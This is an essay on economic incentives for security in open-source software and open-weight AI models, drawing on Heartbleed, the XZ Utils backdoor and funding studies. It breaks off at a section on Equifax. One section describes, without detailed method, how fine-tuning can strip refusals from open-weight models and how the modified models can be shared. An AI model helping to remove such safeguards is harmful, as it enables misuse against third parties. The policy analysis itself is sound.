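# Incentives for security in open-source software and in openly released AI models

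## What decides whether anyone pays for security

Open-source software has source code (the text programmers write) that anyone may read, change, run and pass on, usually for free. Browsers, phones, banks and power companies depend on it. Open-weight AI models are newer and are released in much the same way. A developer posts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Publishers of both usually disclaim liability for any harm that results. Security, the work of keeping attackers from using the software or model to cause harm, therefore depends on someone choosing to spend time or money on it, and it is often unclear who has a reason to.

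Cable and Black, in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024), a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cite an academic estimate that the world's open-source software cost $4.15 billion to produce and has created $8.8 trillion of value, about two thousand times as much. Because the code is free, little of that value reaches the people who write it.

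### Software, models and the people around them

Software usually counts as open source if its licence meets the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The licence must let people modify and redistribute the code, and it may not require a royalty or discriminate against any person, group or field of use. The Initiative included the rule on fields of use because it wanted businesses to join in. The rule also means that a licence forbidding use in cyberattacks isn't open source, though criminal law still applies to the attacker.

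Maintainers review changes to an open-source project, fix its flaws and release new versions. Some are paid for this work, and many do it in their spare time. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make the software do something its user does not want. A famous example is Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, but it does nothing until somebody installs it. A user is anyone who runs the software or builds it into a product, so a bank that runs it is a user, but the bank's customers mostly are not. If thieves use a flaw in the software to steal the customers' records from the bank, the customers are third parties, because they neither made the software nor chose it.

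The developer of an AI model, meaning the organisation that trains it, takes the maintainer's place and also decides how other people get access. It can host the model on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by publishing. A provider of a hosted model can monitor use, restrict access and roll out a fix to everyone at once. A developer that has published weights can't take them back or see who runs them and for what, and a corrected version helps only where people choose to adopt it. Some of the framework's contributors acknowledge these drawbacks despite having a stake in openness, since they work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models openly.

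A person who downloads a model's weights also learns less than one who downloads source code. In its July 2026 guidance on open-source software, CISA wants organisations to judge "open source" AI separately because developers often keep the training data private, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Without that data, an outsider may be unable to tell whether anyone tampered with the model. CyberScoop quotes the same guidance as saying that ordinary open-source code is "no more or less risky than other software", and users can at least inspect that code themselves instead of trusting a vendor.

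Whether anybody does inspect it is a different matter.

### Free riding and harm to others

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep non-payers out. A fix in an open-source library fits this definition almost perfectly. Once it exists, every user can have it, including those who did nothing to help, so each would rather someone else did the work. Economists call this problem free riding. A separate problem is an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. The bank's customers in the example above suffer an externality if the bank saves money by leaving a flaw in place.

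*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, strongly influenced the modern study of both problems in computer security. It argues that insecurity comes from perverse incentives at least as much as from weak technology, and its best evidence concerns cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. These countries must have differed in other ways too, so I wouldn't say the comparison settles anything on its own.

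 The direction does fit the theory, though: the banks that had to pay for failures were the ones that prevented them.

The same logic applies to harm that passes through one party's machine to another's. Varian (2000), in the newspaper column *Managing Online Security Risks*, discussed an attack in which vandals took over poorly protected university computers and used them to shut down Yahoo. This was a nuisance for the universities, but Yahoo bore most of the cost. Anderson, drawing on the column, suggested that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. These rough figures are illustrative, not measured. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure machines to air pollution and traffic congestion, where the person who causes the harm also bears only a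 small part of it.

There is some direct evidence that companies think this way. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives who decide on security budgets and found that they gave little if any thought to externalities. The executives were not a random sample, but they had no obvious motive to make themselves look more selfish than they are. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), calls the resulting underinvestment rational.

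Anderson also borrows the "tragedy of the commons", in which a hundred peasants each add sheep to a shared pasture until no grass is left. People often apply this comparison to open source, where it fits only in part. Extra downloads don't use up the code, but they can use up the maintainers' time, because more users bring more bug reports and more attackers.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far free riding and externalities can push spending down. Suppose that if somebody spends *x* thousand dollars on the security of a piece of open-source software, the chance of a breach is 1/(1 + *x*). With no spending the breach is certain. One thousand dollars halves the chance, and nine thousand brings it down to one in ten. A party that would lose *L* thousand dollars in a breach wants to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

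*x* + *L*/(1 + *x*)

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. This stops being true when *L*/(1 + *x*)² falls to 1, so the party spends √*L* − 1, or nothing if *L* is 1 or less.

Now suppose the software has a hundred users, each of whom would lose $1,000 in a breach. In thousands of dollars, the best amount for each to spend alone is √1 − 1 = 0, so each spends nothing and suffers the breach. If they acted together, they would face a joint loss of $100,000 and spend $9,000. That is $90 each, and it would cut each user's expected loss from $1,000 to $100.

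If third parties would also lose 300 thousand between them, the total loss is 400 thousand and the best spending for society is √400 − 1, or 19 thousand. The users would still spend no more than 9 thousand, however well they organise.

| Whose losses count in the decision | Spending ($ thousand) | Chance of a breach | Spending plus everyone's expected losses ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own | 0 | 100% | 400 |
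| All 100 users' | 9 | 10% | 49 |
| Users' and third parties' | 19 | 5% | 39 |

Nearly all of the saving here comes from organising the users, and counting the third parties' losses saves only another 10 thousand. But that depends on the users having something to lose. If third parties bore the whole 400 thousand, the users would agree to spend nothing even if they were organised.

The formula is highly simplified, and real companies don't know what values to put in it. Gordon and colleagues found in a survey that firms of every kind had trouble putting a dollar value on future losses. The formula also leaves out the choice of whether to publish at all, which matters a great deal for a developer deciding whether to release weights.

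### Whose effort counts

The example assumes that everyone's spending goes into one pot. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian also considers other ways that individual efforts can combine. His three cases can be illustrated with a city's walls. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the enemy will come over at the lowest point, so only the least effort counts. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

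Under total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar of cost does all the work and everyone else rides free. If the worked example had one company that would lose 25 thousand dollars in place of 25 of the hundred users, the company would spend √25 − 1 = 4 thousand on its own, the chance of a breach would fall to one in five, and the other 75 users would pay nothing. This is much better than no spending, but it is less than half of the 9 thousand that would be best for the users as a group. Varian points out that the wrong party may also be doing the work. The company pays because it has the most to lose, even if a maintainer could have done the same job for less.

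Varian shows that reliability is never higher, and is sometimes lower, when the parties decide one after another than when they all decide at once. Whoever goes first can refuse to pay and leave the job to the next party, who will do less of it if the first party is the one that cares more.

In the weakest-link case, nobody can free-ride, because extra effort by one party is wasted unless the others match it. Reliability falls to the level that suits the party that gains least per dollar spent. So when contributors differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. In the best-shot case, as in the total-effort case, one party does all the work.

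Anderson and Moore apply this to software. One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, so writing code is a weakest-link job, while testing depends on the total effort of everyone who does it. They conclude that companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers. An open-source project can't really follow this advice, since it doesn't hire most of the people involved, but the distinction still helps. Finding flaws is close to a total-effort job. Writing the patch is closer to a best-shot job, because one good patch is enough for everyone. Each user then has to install the patch separately, and a third party whose data is held by ten companies stays exposed until the slowest of them has installed it.

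Varian adds an attacker in a short final section. If the defender gets more for each dollar of effort than the attacker does, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker gets more, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The model includes only the defender's own benefit in what the defender gets, but an attacker's gains can include whatever there is to steal from third parties. Externalities therefore seem able to determine which of the two situations the defender ends up in, as well as reduce the defender's budget.

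One remedy is to make somebody pay for the harm. In the worked example, if the users owed the third parties their 300 thousand dollars after a breach, they would count a loss of 400 thousand and spend 19 thousand. This is strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm whether or not it took care. A negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than reasonable care. When security depends on total effort, Varian finds that strict liability works if it falls on the party that can prevent the failure most cheaply. He cautions, however, that placing all the liability on that party is right only in rather special circumstances, and that overgenerous payments could tempt people to get themselves injured. When security depends on the weakest link, strict liability does not work in general, because everyone's share is necessary and a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to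 do theirs. A negligence rule fixes this, since each party escapes liability by meeting the standard of care.

### Why some people pay anyway

People maintain open-source software for several private reasons, so it is in a far better state than the theory alone would predict.

The simplest reason people improve the security of open-source software is that they use it themselves. *A market for trading software issues* (Rao, Link and colleagues, 2019) summarises economic models in which a programmer contributes whenever the improvement is worth more to them than the effort it takes, and others benefit as a by-product. Some of these models add altruism, but one of them can settle into a state with no altruism and no quality, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on goodwill.

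Reputation and paid employment are the next incentives, and they overlap. In their USENIX column *Who Will Pay the Piper for Open Source Software Maintenance?* (2020), Geer and Sieniawski report a strong correlation between having a job and being a top contributor, and some of the most active contributors use work addresses at Microsoft, Google, IBM or Intel. By a rough count, at least a third of the Fortune 500 companies had a company-approved public presence for open-source work. The companies gain recruits and a reputation for technical skill, as well as better software. But Geer and Sieniawski also cite a 2019 survey in which 36% of professional developers said they never contributed to open source and another 28% said they did so less than once a year. So a minority does most of this work, much as Varian would expect.

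A company may also give something away to help sell another product. NVIDIA is providing a free tool for testing and auditing AI agents, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). NVIDIA makes the chips that many AI models run on, so it has reason to want more people running AI safely on their own hardware.

The remaining private reason to pay for security is fear of liability, which is usually weak for people who give software away, because they disclaim liability. It can be stronger for companies that hold other people's money or data. In a Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, firms spend too little on security when clients can't observe the spending, and a law that moves the cost of attacks from clients to firms corrects this. Fear of embarrassment seems to be a poor substitute for liability. Gordon and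 colleagues studied four companies after large breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, and found that such firms raised their security spending at once but usually suffered no significant long-term financial damage. A company that knows this in advance may reasonably delay the extra spending until after its first breach.

All of these except liability and altruism lead people to protect the code that they or their customers depend on, so third parties benefit only where their interests coincide. Rao and colleagues point out that, because the software has no price, nobody learns how much a fix would be worth even to the users who need it. Governments and foundations have started to fund some of the security work that this leaves undone. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) examined 68 security grants from two funders,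 a government-backed agency and a non-profit foundation. Many of the grants went to low-level components that a large number of other programs share.

### Safeguards that protect the user and safeguards that restrain the user

The users discussed so far want security but would like someone else to pay for it. AI models often also have users who want to cause harm. Cable and Black divide the harms from open models by whether the person running the model wants them. A hospital that runs a model with a hidden flaw does not want an attacker to exploit it, but a person who runs a model to make sexual images of someone without their consent intends the harm.

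The same division applies to safeguards. Some protect the user against outsiders, as a patch does, and the user wants to keep them. Others restrain the user to protect other people. For example, a model may be trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a malicious user wants to remove that safeguard. Anderson and Moore described an early form of this in 2006. They wrote about security mechanisms that give one user power over another, with copy protection for music as a leading example.

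The provider of a hosted model controls its safeguards, so users can try to get around them but can't remove them. Users of an open-weight model control the model itself and can strip out its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. Tse and colleagues add that whoever removes them can share the result, so one modification may serve many people. This is another case of Varian's best shot, but here it benefits attackers. They also note that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now limits this kind of misuse mainly to people with resources.

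Safeguards that protect users and restraints on users can overlap. A company that puts a model in front of its customers may want the model's refusals, to avoid a scandal, and may then weaken them by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them too. But the incentives differ. Users may pay too little for a safeguard that protects them, which better organisation or a subsidy could help correct, whereas a malicious user will pay to remove a restraint.

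None of this shows that releasing a given model does harm on balance. Attackers may already have equally good tools, and Cable and Black say that, partly for this reason, security experts have generally come to favour publishing tools that both defenders and attackers can use. The harm from a release depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

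In any actual case, four questions help to find out which of these problems is at work:

1. Who could have prevented the harm? It may be the maintainer or developer, or a user who left a patch uninstalled, and the cheapest preventer is not always the one with the most money.
2. Who paid for prevention, if anybody did, and which of the private reasons did they have?
3. Who was hurt? Users who suffer from their own neglect have a reason to change. Third parties can't fix the problem by being more careful, and often don't know that the software or the model exists.
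4. Could a repair reach the copies in use? The provider of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. A maintainer can only publish a patch and hope that users install it, and someone who wanted the harm will keep the old copy.

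## OpenSSL and XZ Utils: critical code kept by a few volunteers

OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that other programs use. In 2014, a large share of the world's web servers used it for HTTPS, which encrypts connections to keep passwords and card numbers private. On 7 April that year, the project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory. The faulty code had been public for more than two years.

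### How Heartbleed worked

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other end of an encrypted connection is still there. The first computer sends some data and a number giving its length, and the second sends the data back. A correct message might contain the five letters "hello" and the number 5.

An attacker would send the same five letters with a stated length of 65,535 bytes. OpenSSL didn't check this against the amount of data it received, so it copied "hello" into the reply, followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, up to a total of about 64 kilobytes. It sent the reply to the attacker, who could repeat the request. The patch added the missing check, so OpenSSL now discards any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than that of its data.

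An attacker could get passwords, private messages or the server's private key this way, depending partly on luck. A website uses this secret key to prove its identity, so anyone who has it can impersonate the site. A careful operator therefore had to install the patch and then replace both the key and its certificate, the digital document used to confirm that the key belongs to the site.

Nobody had counted the sites using the heartbeat before the disclosure, so *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) uses later data to estimate that 24% to 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. Two days after the disclosure, 60% of these HTTPS sites supported the heartbeat, and 91% of those ran on server software known to use the faulty code. The estimate of about 55% assumes that all of those had started out vulnerable, while the 24%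 estimate counts only the sites that showed signs of a recent enough version of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the hundred most popular websites were vulnerable, including Google and Yahoo.

The same researchers searched traffic records from four sites and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw before the disclosure. Afterwards they saw attempts to exploit it from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. The Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. These taxpayers were third parties who had to file a tax return and had no say in which encryption library the agency used.

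Large sites patched quickly. Within a day, all but five of the top hundred were safe. Among HTTPS sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. Operators did much worse at replacing their keys. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old private key and so gained nothing. A stolen key mostly hurts a site's visitors, so weak incentives may explain some of this neglect, but some of it was ignorance. Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they had not. Patching was 47% higher among the contacted operators, though the messages cost almost nothing to send.

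The last unpatched copies of OpenSSL are very hard to update. In *Open-Source Security*, Sharma (2022) reported that more than 41,000 devices were still vulnerable in July 2022, eight years after OpenSSL published the fix.

### Two thousand dollars a year

OpenSSL had almost nobody to look for a mistake like this. Accounts differ on how many people worked on it full-time. Walden says none in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), and Sharma says two. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, said one in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014). That person was Stephen Henson, who had no other job and lived on contract work for companies that used OpenSSL.

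OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. According to a column in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, this would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. Almost 1,500 reported issues were unanswered when Heartbleed became public.

The $2,000 is a little misleading because OpenSSL had other income. Its foundation sold the developers' time at $250 an hour, and its total revenue, though never above a million dollars a year, far exceeded donations. In April 2014 it had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Customers would pay for particular things they needed, such as a new feature or a certificate of compliance with US government standards. US Department of Defense agencies had funded the certification for a decade, but Marquess thought it did nothing for the code's overall quality and took scarce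 people away from improving it. Code review and general security work would have protected every user, but he wrote that customers, with very few exceptions, did not pay for them.

In the week after the disclosure, about two hundred people sent donations, mostly of $5 or $10, that totaled about $9,000. Marquess was grateful but thought it unrealistic to expect individuals to support the project. He wanted the money to come from the governments and large companies that relied on OpenSSL, and asked for at least six full-time developers.

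On 24 April, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit supported by large technology companies, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund open-source projects that the internet depends on. *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (Linux Foundation, 2014) lists twelve founding backers, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. By the end of May, five more companies had joined and funding had reached $5.4 million (InternetNews, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014). OpenSSL's share paid for two full-time developers and a security audit. Other money went to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, and to the software that keeps computers' clocks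 in sync.

These companies pooled their money, which the hundred users in the earlier worked example failed to do. But they did so only after a disaster, and the sum was modest for some of the richest companies in the world. Spread over three years, $5.4 million is $1.8 million a year for several projects.

The initiative's funding also ran out. OpenSSL (2023), describing its own finances, called the initiative a short-term measure and said that corporate sponsorship was neither large nor stable enough to hire people. Since 2020 its main income has come from support contracts. Just over 70 were active in 2023, and they paid for eight full-time workers. The contracts give a company technical help, fixes for versions that OpenSSL no longer supports for others, or the right to put its own name on OpenSSL's government certificate. OpenSSL can refuse all of these to anyone who doesn't pay, which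 it can't do with a published patch. Selling these contracts solved much of its funding problem, but a small library without worried corporate customers may not have that option.

### What changed at OpenSSL

Walden measured the project before and after Heartbleed. For each measure he fitted one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it:

*y* = *α* + *τD* + *β*₁(*t* − *c*) + *β*₂*D*(*t* − *c*)

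Here *t* is the month, *c* is the cutoff, and *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. *τ* is the size of the sudden jump, and *β*₂ is the change in the trend. Walden used 50 months on each side of April 2014 to study how active the project was. The number of commits (recorded changes to the code) per month jumped by 122 from a starting level of 46, and the number of monthly contributors rose by 14 from a level of seven.

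The code also improved. The project removed support for obsolete systems and insecure old protocols, which helped cut the code's size by about 11%. It began requiring a second person to review every change, and the number of automated tests rose from 42 to 152. Some other improvements may be partly cosmetic. For instance, the deepest nesting of instructions fell from 13 levels to 7 in the same month that the developers reformatted all their code.

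The count of known vulnerabilities is harder to read.

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Reported per year | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Average severity (out of 10) | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

Only five of the 91 flaws reported in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already there, but nobody had found them. Someone who judged OpenSSL by the number of reported flaws would wrongly conclude that it was safest just before Heartbleed and became dangerous once people started to fix it. Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking. This makes it hard to measure what security funding achieves, because the most obvious measure goes up when the work succeeds.

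It's unclear how much of the improvement came from money. Heartbleed also made OpenSSL famous, and many volunteers arrived, although 331 of the 554 people who contributed afterwards did so only once. Google tested the code for free with OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs large amounts of malformed input until something breaks, a technique known as fuzzing. Sixteen of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports name the technique that found the flaw. All sixteen name fuzzing, and nine credit Google's service. Only one report credits the audit that the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for. Still, by the end of 2014 the project had four funded full-time developers, and it's hard to believe that so much rewriting would have happened without them. Walden had no comparison project and interviewed only one developer, and he warns against generalising from a single case.

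### Why maintainers do security work, and why they stop

Marquess thought OpenSSL's developers worked out of pride in their craft and a sense of responsibility. In surveys, open-source contributors report broadly similar motives, but security is only a small part of what motivates them.

In 2020 the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard surveyed contributors to open-source projects. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reports that 1,196 people answered at least one question about their contributions and just over 600 finished the survey. They contributed mainly to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn, and to do creative or enjoyable work. BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time* reports that respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their time on security and showed little desire to spend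 more. Lack of pay doesn't fully explain this, because 52% of them had jobs that specifically paid them to write open-source software, and their employers were also paying for features.

Tidelift sells maintenance of open-source software and passes some of the money to maintainers. Its 2024 survey covered 437 maintainers, of whom 60% were unpaid (Gooding, 2024, *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source*). The surveyed maintainers spent 11% of their time on security (*Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior*), about three times the share in Tidelift's 2021 survey (*Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security*). The 11% is compatible with the 2.27% from 2020, since maintainers have to deal with vulnerability reports that ordinary contributors never see.

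In the 2024 survey, 60% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* breaks down the 58% in an earlier Tidelift survey into 22% who had quit and 36% who had considered it. These figures sound worse than they are, because the question was about quitting "a project", so someone who maintains five projects and once dropped a sixth counts as having quit. But people who gave up open source altogether are unlikely to answer a survey of maintainers. In the earlier survey, 38% said they weren't paid enough to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the survey before that.

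*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers whose projects had already had a published vulnerability, and interviewed 22 of them. Their biggest general difficulties were that they didn't trust the other code their projects relied on and didn't understand enough about handling vulnerabilities. Many had not turned on free security tools because they didn't know about them or thought them unnecessary. Some ignored vulnerability reports, even though their projects had been vulnerable before. They most often asked for help sorting real reports from false alarms, help setting up the tools, and money set aside for security. The maintainers volunteered for the study from a pool of 1,920 suitable projects and probably care more about security than most, so the typical project may well be in a worse state.

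### XZ Utils

Ten years after Heartbleed, someone exploited a volunteer maintainer's exhaustion. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in almost every Linux system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years without pay. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. During the spring and summer of 2022, several strangers to the project complained on its mailing list that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to let someone else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, reminded them that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. By 2023, Tan was publishing releases.

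The complainers disappeared once they got what they wanted. Many investigators suspect that they and Tan were the same person or group, perhaps working for a government, but nobody has publicly established who they were.

In February and March 2024 Tan released two versions of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. The target was OpenSSH, one of the first projects that the Core Infrastructure Initiative had funded. OpenSSH doesn't itself use XZ, but several Linux distributors had modified it, and their changes loaded XZ's compression library as a side effect. On a system with the backdoor, anyone who held a secret key could run any command without logging in.

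Tan hid the malicious code in compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking the code and building it into the library appeared only in the packaged releases that distributors download, not in the public repository where developers normally read a project's source. In 2023 Tan had also persuaded the team running OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that had found many flaws in OpenSSL, to switch off a feature in its tests of XZ that might have exposed the backdoor.

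Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor while measuring the speed of PostgreSQL, an open-source database. He noticed that logins to his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks before. He traced the delay to XZ's library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions and frequently updated editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Distributors went back to older versions within days, and nobody has reported a victim. If the backdoor had stayed hidden until the next round of stable releases, Jia Tan, who had planted it, could have had access to many of the world's servers, and most of the people harmed would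 never have heard of XZ Utils.

Collin could have prevented the attack by refusing to share control, but he would have had to carry on alone with work he was struggling to do. The Linux distributors and the companies that ship XZ in their products were better placed to prevent it. Any of them could have paid a trusted second maintainer, and Collin would then have had no reason to give in to the complaints.

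The attack also made it harder for maintainers to accept help. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 66% of maintainers said they had become less trusting of changes from people outside their projects. Ayala and colleagues began collecting answers in April 2024, days after the attack was discovered, which may partly explain why mistrust ranked so high among the difficulties maintainers reported to them. Tired maintainers need new helpers, but most new helpers start as Tan did, by sending in useful work under an unfamiliar name.

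### Do many readers make code safe?

The best-known argument for the security of open-source software comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In other words, if everyone can read the code, somebody will notice what is wrong with it.

Heartbleed doesn't fit this view well. The programmer who wrote the faulty code had also co-written the heartbeat specification, and the OpenSSL team reviewed the code before accepting it. Marquess pointed out that multinational companies and governments with huge resources then used it for two years without reporting a problem, and that academic researchers who could have built their reputations by finding the flaw also missed it. He concluded that the real mystery is why this doesn't happen more often.

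All of those people could have read the code, but each had good reason to suppose that someone else already had, so free riding affects code review as much as funding. Even free automatic checking lapsed. Coverity, a tool that scans source code for mistakes, first examined OpenSSL in 2006, and the developers fixed several of the bugs it found. But there is no mention of it in their records between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after Heartbleed. Coverity might not have caught Heartbleed, which was a difficult kind of bug for such tools, but the gap suggests that a free tool is of little use to a project if nobody has time to read the results.

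But once people examined OpenSSL closely, they found 91 vulnerabilities in three years. Groups at Google and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, also discovered Heartbleed independently within two weeks of each other. Raymond's claim seems to hold for code that many people examine, but publishing the source does not by itself attract reviewers.

XZ Utils is stronger evidence on both sides. Reading the public repository would not have revealed the whole backdoor, because Tan had left out the part that activated it. Freund first noticed a delay in a running program, which a user of closed software could also have done. But because the code was open, he could trace the delay through several layers of other people's code and publish the evidence for anyone to check. With closed software, he would probably have had to report a slow login to the vendor and wait. Luck also played a large part.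 Freund looked into a half-second delay because it mattered to his own work on PostgreSQL, and other users benefited from his investigation without paying for it.

### Does money buy security?

Funding has paid for a lot of work on open-source projects, and some of that work has removed vulnerabilities. But nobody has yet shown convincingly that funded projects suffer fewer or less harmful attacks.

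Meyers, Brackett and Scott (2024) found no earlier large study of the question, so they attempted one in the Atlantic Council's *O$$ security*. They took the 1,000 most popular packages from each of two large collections of open-source code, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An automatic tool checked whether each package had funding from any of six sources, including Tidelift, Google's summer programme for new contributors, and the donation services GitHub Sponsors and Open Collective. A second tool, the OpenSSF Scorecard, scored each project from zero to ten on its security practices, such as whether somebody reviews changes and whether the project fuzz-tests its code.

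Funded projects usually scored higher than unfunded ones. In Python, the difference was about a point or more for projects with money from Tidelift, Open Collective or sponsors of the whole organisation. The results for JavaScript were less consistent. Some kinds of funding made no difference, and funded projects were less likely to use tools that keep their dependencies up to date. Projects with several funders scored better in both languages. Sponsorship of individual developers did not seem to matter much.

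Projects that are already well run are also better at attracting sponsors, so the direction of cause is unclear, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge. The study also looked at projects at a single point in time and recorded whether they had funding, not how much, so it can't really show what effect more money has. Some of the correlation is nearly automatic, because Tidelift requires the projects it pays to publish a security policy, and the Scorecard gives points for having one.

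Tidelift itself has some evidence on timing. It paid 26 projects to improve parts of their Scorecard marks, and over twenty months their scores rose steadily while those of other projects stayed level or fell. Fifty-five percent of the maintainers were neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to do so. Tidelift also reports that paid maintainers in its 2024 survey were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to carry out important security and maintenance practices. Both the Scorecard and survey results favour the product Tidelift sells, and the comparison group for the Scorecard result is vague, but it is unsurprising that maintainers do more of this work when they are paid for it.

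The bigger problem is that the Scorecard measures good habits, which are only loosely related to security. An expensive audit that found and fixed ten serious flaws might not change a project's score at all. Active maintenance does raise the score, and Jia Tan, who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, was a very active maintainer.

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) gives better evidence of what funding causes. It studies the main programme of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, the government-backed funder whose grants Ruohonen and colleagues examined. The programme gives open-source projects contracts of at least €50,000, lasting six months to two years. The study compared 12 code repositories from four funded projects with 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance. For each funded repository, a statistical model combined the histories of the unfunded ones to estimate what would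 have happened without the money. The measured effect is the difference between this estimate and what actually happened.

Commits were about 144% higher than the model predicted (an effect of 0.89 on a logarithmic scale). Proposed changes rose by 138%, accepted changes by 176% and newly reported issues by 249%. Domenech Burin found no clear effect on the number of contributors, releases or resolved issues. She suggests that the money led existing developers to do more work without bringing in new ones, and that a shortage of maintainers may be the limit that money alone does not remove.

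That reading fits OpenSSL in early 2014, which had $100,000 of contracts and nobody to do the work. But none of these outcomes measures security. The agency signs contracts for programming work, so a rise in programming activity is unsurprising. More reported issues could mean more active users or more bugs. The estimates are also very uncertain because they are based on only four projects, and Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, treats them as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its exact size. She would have preferred to compare the funded projects with applicants that the agency had shortlisted but could not afford, but those projects had not agreed to the use of their data.

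Funders who pay specifically for security can point to more direct results. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that 71 projects in its security fund fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities that its own scanning tool had found, and GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a further 67 projects that AI systems depend on. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Linux Foundation's security arm, counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed across more than 60 funded projects. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the two funders, because an automatic scanner flags many minor flaws, and a single flaw like Heartbleed can matter more than a thousand of them. Neither funder says how many of the flaws the projects would have fixed anyway.

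A funder with more good applicants than money could fairly test whether grants improve security if it chose among them by lottery. It could then follow the projects that did and didn't get grants for several years, measuring how long serious flaws remain in the code and how quickly each project repairs them. The funder would also need to check who receives the money. If a foundation had offered XZ Utils a grant in 2023, the obvious person to pay would have been the new maintainer who was doing most of the work, and who added a backdoor to the software in 2024.

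## Apache Struts and Log4j: free fixes that users did not install

In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three largest credit reporting companies in the United States. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit for building web applications. Unlike OpenSSL, which had lacked people to find and fix its flaws, Struts had volunteers who had published a patch two months before the theft began, but Equifax hadn't installed it.

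### How Equifax missed the patch

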